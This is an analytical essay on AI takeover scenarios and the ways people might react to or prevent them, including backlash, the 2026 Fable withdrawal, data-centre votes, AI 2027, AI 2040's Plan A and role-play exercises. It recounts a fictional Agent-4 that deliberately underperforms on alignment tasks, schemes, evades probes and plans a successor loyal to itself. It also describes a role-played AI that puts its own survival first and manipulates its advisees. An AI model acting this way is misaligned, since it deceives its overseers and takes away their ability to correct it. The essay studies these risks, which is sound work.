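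Beliefs have more effect once people organise around them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals threatened by AI may organise more effectively than they did. He also expects "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, to mobilise in response. Their conflict with "anti-AI radicals" could end in regulation, violence, or a loyalist victory that leaves AI more entrenched.

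Lock-in makes the timing of a reaction important. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and once a country has laid thousands of miles of track, changing the width is very expensive. A protest that could redirect AI today might achieve nothing after hospitals and armies have reorganised around it. Lock-in can also protect restraints. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centres that use large amounts of water, which only another public vote can reverse.

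Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce different paths from the American one. If one region lost control gradually, others might learn from its mistakes. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that give up AI's economic benefits may become weaker than those that don't. Uneven adoption helps only if the cautious countries can still protect themselves.

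The last two mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites Nozawa and colleagues, who found that children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People who are attached to AI companions may oppose restrictions on them. The second mechanism, "reactance", works in the opposite direction. When people feel that something is taking away a freedom they value, they try to get it back. An AI carer that constantly tells its user what to do might provoke this response, so the same product could create both defenders and opponents of AI.

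### The social singularity

The "technological singularity" is a point at which AI progress becomes so rapid that it transforms the world. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden change in society that happens because people expect a technological singularity. It occurs when their reactions become strong enough to redirect how companies and governments develop, use or regulate AI. It can happen before the technological singularity and may prevent it altogether. It may also fail, or provoke a crackdown that delays change for decades.

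Jedlička admits that he offers no systematic procedure for turning these mechanisms into scenarios. He does not rule out AI takeover attempts, which could happen regardless of what the public is arguing about. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

The first limit is serious because nearly all of his mechanisms can push a path in either direction, so we can't predict which way it will turn by listing them. They give us good reason to doubt that one smooth path is the only possibility, but no reason to think the alternatives are safer.

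### Scenarios that change what they describe

A published takeover scenario can affect the chance of takeover because its readers include people who build and regulate AI. They may try to prevent what it describes, but they may also conclude from it that a rival is about to win.

The second effect has a precedent. In the late 1950s, American estimates suggested that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. It had only a handful in 1961, but by then fear of a "missile gap" had helped build support for a large expansion of the American arsenal.

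The developer in the previous section's example, who valued a safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.2, and nobody building superintelligence at 0.8, shows how the two effects compete. If the developer thinks the rival is 50% likely to build, building is the better choice only when the chance of takeover is below about 56%. Suppose the developer puts that chance at 60% and holds back. Then a vivid story about a race raises the developer's estimate of the rival's chance of building to 75%. Holding back is now worth 0.75 × 0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × 0.8, where p is the chance of takeover, and building is the better choice whenever p is below about 76%. The developer will therefore switch to building unless the story also raises their estimate of p above that threshold.

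Prevention also makes a scenario hard to judge afterwards. Before January 1, 2000, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, so people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. If AI takeover never happens, people may disagree about today's scenarios in the same way.

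An author can reduce these problems by stating what the outcome depends on. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that officials who hear that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how a forecast changes under different policies. Readers then learn what might prevent the event as well as how likely it is.

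### Technologies that people have restrained

The Luddites lost after the British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Other attempts to restrain a technology have done better, though none is a close match for AI.

In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers largely complied until the following February, when scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, in California. As with AI, experts raised the alarm before any disaster. But the pause lasted only months, few companies had money at stake, and many of the researchers depended on government grants that could require them to follow the rules. By contrast, the largest AI companies have private investors and expect enormous profits.

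Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for rivalry between states. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, yet only nine have them today. Treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium in secret all helped limit their spread. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to monitor in a similar way. However, the same chips have many harmless uses, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also did not stop the countries that already had them from building thousands more.

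The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. An AI treaty that relied on promises would have the same weakness, and a hidden AI project might be harder to recognise than a weapons laboratory.

Local opposition and rising costs restrained nuclear power in the United States. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, while France built most of its fleet in the same period. Data centres face similar opposition today. But Americans who kept a reactor out of their town avoided the risk of an accident there, whereas a country that decides not to build superintelligence is still exposed to one that another country builds. Refusing AI may also mean giving up more, since none of these earlier technologies was expected to do nearly every kind of work.

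### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Events in 2026 offer a more direct test. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

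Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, officials reacted to what they thought the finding meant, much as Jedlička would expect. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the real motive was a feud over military uses of Claude.

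The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that this effectively restored the situation before the government intervened. The order had not told Anthropic to stop training models, and the company's other models had stayed available. The order's only direct restraint on research was to keep foreign employees from using the two new models.

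It did have a lasting effect on how companies release models. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable systems. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the Cato Institute, in a 2026 commentary, have very different politics, but both concluded that the country now had a de facto licensing system.

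The government was concerned about hacking, not takeover. But the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block a model over hacking could also forbid companies to fully automate AI research. Such a ban would affect development itself and interrupt one of the main routes to a sudden takeover.

### The votes against data centres

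On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. They favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures were narrower than a ban. Some apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. Voters favoured these limits even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by an opposition group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

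The effect on AI development is much less clear. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts companies expect to open by 2027. A broader count suggests a larger effect. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that the tracking project Data Center Watch found local opposition of all kinds had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025. The project's author warned that some of the increase might reflect a boom in construction.

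The elections for governor could matter more than the local measures. Democrats who had campaigned partly on pausing data centre construction won in Texas and Georgia, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Texas, Georgia and Ohio together have over 40% of planned American capacity. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reports that by the next morning, OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower their expectations for computing capacity in 2027. But approved projects will mostly continue, and others may move to states more willing to host them.

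Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, describes how the backlash against data centres has already led President Trump to defend the industry. Voters' motives also limit how much their votes can reduce the risk of takeover. Many people objected to electricity bills, water use and pollution, which a company could fix without making its AI any safer. A shortage of computing power might still allow more time for safety research, but only if somebody used the time for that.

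### Anthropic's call for an option to slow down

AI companies can react to the danger too. On June 4, five days before it released Fable, Anthropic published an essay on how much of the company's research AI now does. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier AI development if necessary. But Anthropic would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

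Anthropic placed a small restraint on Fable by limiting its help with developing advanced language models, citing concern about accelerating progress. Critics suggested Anthropic might be trying to keep its models from helping competitors. The company had planned to hide from users when Fable passed such a request to a weaker model, but reversed that decision after a backlash from the AI community.

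The essay did not commit Anthropic to stop anything, so it did not by itself alter frontier development. Anthropic resembles the developer in the numerical example, who would prefer that nobody built superintelligence but has reason to keep going while rivals might build it. The call for a slowdown would start to matter if other companies and governments agreed to terms that each could check.

### Reactions that come too late

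The events of 2026 are all consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Governments still need voters and taxpayers, and companies still need workers, so the argument implies that human reactions should have some force today. Kulveit and colleagues expect that force to fade as AI replaces people. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence against scenarios in which the public never reacts, but they don't show whether its reactions would work after another decade of automation.

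The speed of a public reaction matters as much as its strength. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people lose the ability to regain control once they can no longer overrule AI on half of all important decisions. The public becomes alarmed when the share reaches 20%, and governments take four years to halt its growth. If the share grows by 20% a year, it reaches 0.2 × 1.2⁴, or about 41%, and the reaction succeeds. If it grows by 40% a year, it reaches about 77%, and the same reaction fails. Evidence of public anger alone therefore can't settle the dispute.

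Governments can also lift a restriction, as the US government did with its June order after less than three weeks. Dependence on AI would make such reversals more likely. Withdrawing Fable caused relatively little disruption because customers could go back to older models. If a future system ran a country's hospitals and power grid, and nobody remembered how to run them without it, an order to switch it off could cause a disaster within hours. Economic dependence is already growing. The Hindustan Times article cites a Goldman Sachs projection that AI investment will account for 1.9% of American GDP in 2026.

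Jedlička concedes part of this. He thinks societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that escaped are around to draw the lesson. AI smarter than humans could also disrupt this self-correction. A scenario that relies on public resistance to prevent takeover therefore needs to specify when people resist, what they can still switch off by then, and what they would lose by doing so.

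## How narrative scenarios choose their branch points

*AI 2027* is unusually specific about when people could still stop a takeover. In October 2027, a committee of ten votes on whether an AI company should keep using a system that may be scheming against it. In one version they vote to continue and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, while in the other they vote to slow down, and people keep control and begin to settle the solar system. How much readers can learn from this branch point depends on why the authors chose it.

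### Writing the story forward

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time. The first period ran from the present to the middle of 2025, and each later one was written by asking what would happen next, until the story reached an ending. The story was scrapped and started over many times. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. According to *AI 2027*, the story wasn't written to reach any particular ending. The first ending completed was the takeover.

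The "race" ending of AI 2027 is a best guess at what would happen. The hopeful "slowdown" ending goes back to a point late in the story and describes what would most likely happen from there if people stayed in control. A doctor could similarly describe the usual course of an illness that kills nine patients in ten, and then the most common way in which patients recover. Both descriptions might be accurate, but someone who read only those two might think the odds were even.

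Because the scenario is written forward, errors in each period also carry into the next. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then it mostly extends trends in computing power and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, and the advances placed in 2027 could plausibly come up to about five times faster or slower. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the government's fight over Fable. These are real successes, but they provide little evidence about how a committee would vote in the more speculative part of the story.

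The story could also have branched at several other points. In July 2027, rival American companies ask for regulation to slow the leading company, but it already has the president's support. In August, American diplomats consider an arms control treaty for AI, but their government prefers to extend its lead, and Chinese overtures fail. The authors explored many other branches while writing and invited readers to add their own, so the single published fork is not evidence that no others exist.

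### The vote on Agent-4

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each of which thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they achieve a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is two months behind.

Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks and for appearing honest, which is not quite the same as being honest. It comes to want to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

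OpenBrain, whose cybersecurity Agent-4 runs, has only circumstantial evidence of this. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a system worse, so the improvement suggests Agent-4 was deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no work-related reason to. But the probes produce false alarms, and each anomaly might have an innocent explanation.

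A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotages DeepCent or negotiates a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed, with more safety training and better monitoring.

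The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two members would have to change their minds to reverse the decision. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both exist before the story splits, so they don't explain why two members vote differently. The branch illustrates how close the decision might be without identifying what would tip it. Judging by the committee's arguments, the case for continuing would be weaker with clearer evidence of scheming, a longer lead over DeepCent, or a treaty already in place. People would have to work on all of these well before October 2027.

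In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. By November it is using Agent-5, which soon becomes a trusted adviser to much of the American government. China, frightened of its own AI as well as America's, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. That puts the point of no return about two months after the vote and two and a half years before the killing.

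Almost everything people can see during those years looks good. The economy booms and most diseases become curable. In 2029, America and China end an arms race by replacing their AI systems with Consensus-1, which the two systems designed together and which is secretly a compromise between their goals. In 2030 it releases biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

### What the slowdown ending still needs

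The vote to slow down doesn't even switch Agent-4 off. To reach the good ending, a good deal more has to go right:

- Investigators have to catch Agent-4. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets the copies communicate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. Only then do its leaders shut Agent-4 down.
- A weaker but more transparent system has to be good enough. OpenBrain builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, and it speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.
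- Researchers have to find a training method that instils the right goals, and they have until about January 2028 to do it.
- Rival American companies have to give way. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, and it works because the rivals' leaders cooperate.
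- China has to fall behind again without starting a war. The slowdown costs OpenBrain its lead, which it regains with its extra computing power and with cyberattacks that slow DeepCent by up to 40%.
- The systems have to remain aligned once people can no longer follow their reasoning. With Safer-4, the first superintelligence, the safety team knows it has only one chance.
- Nobody on the Oversight Committee may use the AI to seize power, although some members fantasise about it.
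- DeepCent's superintelligence, which is misaligned, has to settle for a bargain with Safer-4, and Safer-4 has to report that bargain honestly to the White House.

Some of these depend on OpenBrain's skill, some on luck and some on what other people decide. If each of the eight had an 85% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all eight would happen about 27% of the time (0.85⁸). The numbers are invented, but they show how the vote could be very valuable and still usually fail. The vote is an intervention point because it raises the chance that people keep control, but it isn't an off-ramp on its own, because OpenBrain continues racing towards superintelligence.

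The authors think slowing down is the better choice, but they say the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they would not recommend it as a plan. They also leave open whether the committee ever gives its power back to democratic institutions.

Catching Agent-4 may be the hardest step to believe. A system that outperforms every human researcher and guards the company's network might not let anyone lock its memory. Agent-4 could be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at office politics, and the committee could act before it found out. Still, AI 2027 treats it as very plausible that nobody would catch the scheming.

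The branch also depends on OpenBrain having a comfortable lead over other American companies. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead starts with two of them only one month behind, so a two-month pause would leave OpenBrain behind two companies that its committee doesn't control. It also differs from the original in what happens when OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned.

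### Moving the branch to 2029

The project's next major scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and puts the decisive choice earlier, before the dangerous system exists. In 2029, the American president proposes an end to the race and China accepts. Without the deal, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030. The main path now includes the treaty that American officials dismissed in *AI 2027*, and governments make the decisive choice instead of a committee inside one company.

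According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the deal begins with crude measures that are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and the companies that supply them declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies stop all new training but can keep running existing models, while technicians install devices that would reveal any secret training. In 2030, research resumes under a group of countries called the Consortium. Companies must publish nearly all their research methods and may increase their systems' abilities only as fast as the agreed limits allow.

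By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses again. These systems spend the next five years working on alignment inside data centres built to prevent them from escaping. The world resumes advancing towards superintelligence in 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

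The authors recommend the deal and its implementation, and predict what would follow. According to Astral Codex Ten, America makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, including by cheating. China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The prediction is therefore open to the objection that China would refuse or that a secret project would win, but not to the objection that no American president would behave this way.

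The authors compare this path, Plan A, with four others. For each path, Hamamoto reports how long co-author Eli Lifland expects it to take to get from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over, if the United States attempts that path from early 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Lifland's median time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China that each side can check | About 6 years | The deal may collapse |
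| B: fight China | Sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the extra time for safety | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | It may start a war |
| C: burn the lead | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years, or 1.5 with domestic regulation | A few months are too few |
| D: race | Develops AI at nearly full speed | About 1 year | Safety gets very little time or money |
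| S: shut it down | Halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years | No estimate | The race may resume before anyone is ready |

Plan C leads into the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which was the scenario's hopeful branch in 2025. By 2026, it is one of the paths the authors advise against, and they call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan".

They object much less strongly to Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their view that the choice depends on how long a deal with China would last and on whether more capable AI would help with safety research. Someone who expects a lasting deal and little help from more capable AI should prefer a shutdown. They themselves expect the opposite on both counts, but they are unsure.

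### Where the deal could fail

Plan A has to hold from 2029 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten points out that nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades before lapsing, while the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years.

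Another danger is that one side hides chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. The scenario's main text is a little more optimistic, according to Hamamoto. In it, about 1% of the computing power is unaccounted for in the records. Satellite images later reveal half of that, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

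*AI 2027* includes a rule of thumb that a project with 5% of the computing power does research about 5% as fast. By that rule, a project with 1.5% would need about 67 years to match one year of an open race. In practice it would need less time, because it could read everyone else's published methods and chips would keep improving. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team estimates somewhat more than a decade, which is uncomfortably close to the length of the deal.

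That estimate assumes that the hidden project makes no revolutionary discovery. In the comments under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reader asked what would happen if the project found a brain-like design that needed far less computing power. The reply was that such leaps have been rare among people with much less computing power than the leaders. That's a fair answer, but the past may be a poor guide once the researchers include AI systems as good as the best human experts. Plan A recommends keeping the finished models secret partly because of hidden projects. On its default path, AI goes from surpassing top experts to superintelligence in only two months, so a stolen model could make up for years of slow work.

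Plan A also allows the world to build far more computing power than it has today, while the deal prevents companies from using it to race. Tom Davidson, whose criticism appears in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, calls this "dry tinder" because if the deal collapsed, companies could quickly use the chips to race even faster than they had before it. A version of the plan that limited chips instead of algorithms would reduce this danger and be easier to enforce.

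Under the proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal ends, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys its chips so that America can't use them. The roles are reversed in Mongolia. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that each side might also hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if this threat is reliable, the inspections work, and hidden projects are a serious enough danger to justify moving quickly.

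### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project presents its proposals as a story partly to test them. In the method described in its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a policy's supporter writes a detailed, plausible scenario in which the policy improves the outcome. At every step, they ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could serve its own interests better by doing something else.

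Many proposals turn out to be vague as soon as someone questions them. People who want America to "beat China" to human-level AI rarely say what America should do with a one-year lead. It could attack Chinese data centres, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These choices lead to very different futures.

A law that makes AI companies pay for harm their systems cause would do little to change OpenBrain's choice in October 2027. The company can keep using Agent-4 and risk a takeover, or shut it down and risk losing to DeepCent. The law has little effect on this choice because no court could collect damages after a takeover. The project accepts that such a law might still help against criminals who misuse AI, but the law's supporters would need a different scenario to show this.

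The method also changed the project's own plan. The writers wanted America and China to agree to a pause before AI could do all the coding at an AI company. When they wrote this down, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added an emergency programme to develop it earlier in the story, because the intervention point in 2029 depended on one several years before. Verification also became a more urgent priority for them in the real world.

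A policy that passes the test may still be a bad one. The equilibrium question also has limits. A reader of the project's post objected that political leaders often act from ego or on a whim. The project allows for ignorance and failures to coordinate but asks writers to state them openly. This is sensible, but a writer who starts from incentives could easily overlook the kind of public reaction Jedlička describes, in which people respond to what they believe AI is doing.

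The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of the narrative form. A story can't easily show which parts its writers are confident about, because nobody writes that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Readers may argue over details that don't matter. Writers may become more confident because they have been concrete, yet remain confused about the parts they skipped. The project thinks the greatest danger is perhaps that everyone becomes anchored to one path that was never very likely.

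Its remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points and branches. The five plans in *AI 2040* partly do this, but they branch only on what America does. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expresses regret that the authors say so little about what would happen if AI progressed more slowly than they expect.

### Objections to the branches

A review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website objects to the good branch of *AI 2027*, finding only the race ending realistic. *AI 2027* concedes much of this by describing its alignment assumptions as optimistic. But the review compares only the paths that *AI 2027* presents. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain still builds superintelligence within months, so if that slowdown fails, it would show that a brief one isn't enough. A ten-year slowdown or a treaty signed before anyone had built Agent-4 might still work.

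Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2025 that the race ending lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. In that ending, AI has cured most diseases by 2029, yet a year later people are helpless against engineered ones. He thinks similar advances should have given them better air filters, faster vaccines and software that is much harder to hack.

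The best reply to Buterin's objection is that by 2029 the systems planning the attack also design the medicines and run the factories, so people would be relying on their attacker for protection. The objection is much stronger for the period before 2029, and for a world in which several companies have comparable systems. Independent systems could then check one another's work, unless they struck a bargain like the one between the American and Chinese systems in the story.

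Another objection is that Agent-4 might stall the research that was supposed to make takeover possible. If people can't reliably give an AI the goals they want, Agent-4 might not be able to either, so it would have good reason to distrust Agent-5. AI 2027 addresses this problem. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work on it at 60 times human speed, so each copy gets about ten years of thinking time in two months. Agent-4 can also build copies of itself into the new design, and it gives Agent-5 the fairly simple goal of keeping the world safe for Agent-4.

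These advantages make success plausible, but they don't guarantee it. Even if the objection were right, people wouldn't necessarily be safe. The paper lists the difficulty of aligning a successor among the reasons a misaligned AI might try to escape early. An early attempt by a weaker system would be more dangerous in the short run, but people would have a better chance of noticing and defeating it.

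Critics of Plan A say that it needs too many unlikely things to happen. Both governments have to agree, the inspections have to work, and the deal has to survive several changes of leadership. Friedman notes that the individual authors give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening. Low odds are a much stronger objection to a forecast than to a recommendation, because a plan with a 10% chance of happening can be worth pursuing if the alternatives are bad enough and the attempt does little harm. Astral Codex Ten adds that major political changes tend to happen during crises, when governments turn to whatever plausible plan is available.

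Friedman's more important complaint is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. Plan A fails the project's own test here. The authors expect the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, since it would reduce their power. But they assume that the American government acts in the best interests of the country and the world, so they never have to show how the government overcomes that opposition.

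A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if voters come to hate AI companies, candidates could compete to offer the simplest solution, and the winner might take the companies over. Plan B combines the major companies' work under the president, but only to fight China. None of the five plans explores a government that takes control of the companies because voters demand it and then decides what to do about China.

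## What role-play exercises reveal about decisions

A scenario's sole author decides what every president, executive and AI system in it will do. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games for the American government during the Cold War, pointed out that even the most imaginative analyst can't list the things that would never occur to them. In a tabletop exercise, several people play the different parts and share the decisions.

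Each player takes a role, such as the American president, the head of an AI company or, in some exercises, the AI itself. Players have goals that the others may not know. In each turn, they bargain and choose what to do, sometimes in secret. A facilitator then quickly decides what follows from their choices and describes the new situation. After a few hours, the group has produced a path to some ending, and no single person planned it. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both drew on exercises of this kind.

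In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one game. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a president, a White House chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. His AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

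When the other players can't see such a roll, they have to decide how far to trust an AI without knowing its goals, as real officials would. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to imagine that uncertainty when they wrote the committee's 6–4 vote, because they already knew that Agent-4 was scheming.

### Agreements in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a board game about the race to build advanced AI. Usually, four teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but that the result "just doesn't work". They also built an online version, which they find less instructive than playing in person.

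The game's facilitators reviewed 43 games from 2020 to 2024, almost 200 hours of play, and concluded that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were hard to sustain. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

Players often recognized an international deal as an off-ramp, but found keeping to it harder than signing it. This fits the worry that Plan A's deal between America and China might not last ten years. But the evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because the review relies on the facilitators' own reflections. The facilitators also helped decide what happened in each game, so their views about how easily agreements break may have influenced the pattern they later found.

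### Two versions of the AI Futures Project's game

According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project has run its exercise over 30 times. Each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it thinks the story stops being anything like a robust prediction after that point, when it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

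Most of the AI Futures Project's games end with superintelligence, which is sometimes misaligned and sometimes does what people intended. In some games, governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. The project gives no figure for how often the AI takes over.

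Two variants of the game show how much can depend on which government wants a deal. In one, which resembled Plan A, the American government was unusually worried and competent and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the AIs won easily when China was the unusually worried and competent government and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life.

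A player in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. In the first game, America could expect to win the race if talks failed, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing America to support it. In the second game, China had nothing to offer an American government that wasn't worried about takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

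If this is right, an off-ramp available to America might not be available to China. However, the two games had different AI goals and different groups of players, so we can't tell how much of the contrast came from bargaining power.

The second game also produced details that a scenario writer might easily miss. The American companies' safety tests looked for flagrantly harmful behaviour, but this AI sought power within ethical limits, so it passed. Important decision-makers came to rely on AI advisers, which used conflicts between people to pursue their own goals. During a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions, a branch point that would be missing from a scenario that treats the company as a single actor.

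### RAND's simulated emergencies

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and focus on one crisis at a time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a person can. By late 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of its AGI centre. In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in an emergency.

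In RAND's exercises, players discuss a crisis and recommend a response, then learn what happened next and discuss it again. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' first recommendations can't prevent the events of the second turn. The exercises show where players' advice diverges, but they can't show how often a crisis would end in takeover.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four groups that role-played the same loss-of-control scenario. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

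In every group, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and America should move forces to deter it from acting elsewhere, for example against Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, America should build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, America should work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

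The players thought America could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A government that blamed the wrong party in the first week could therefore have damaged the relationship it needed in the second. The players partly avoided this problem by looking for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

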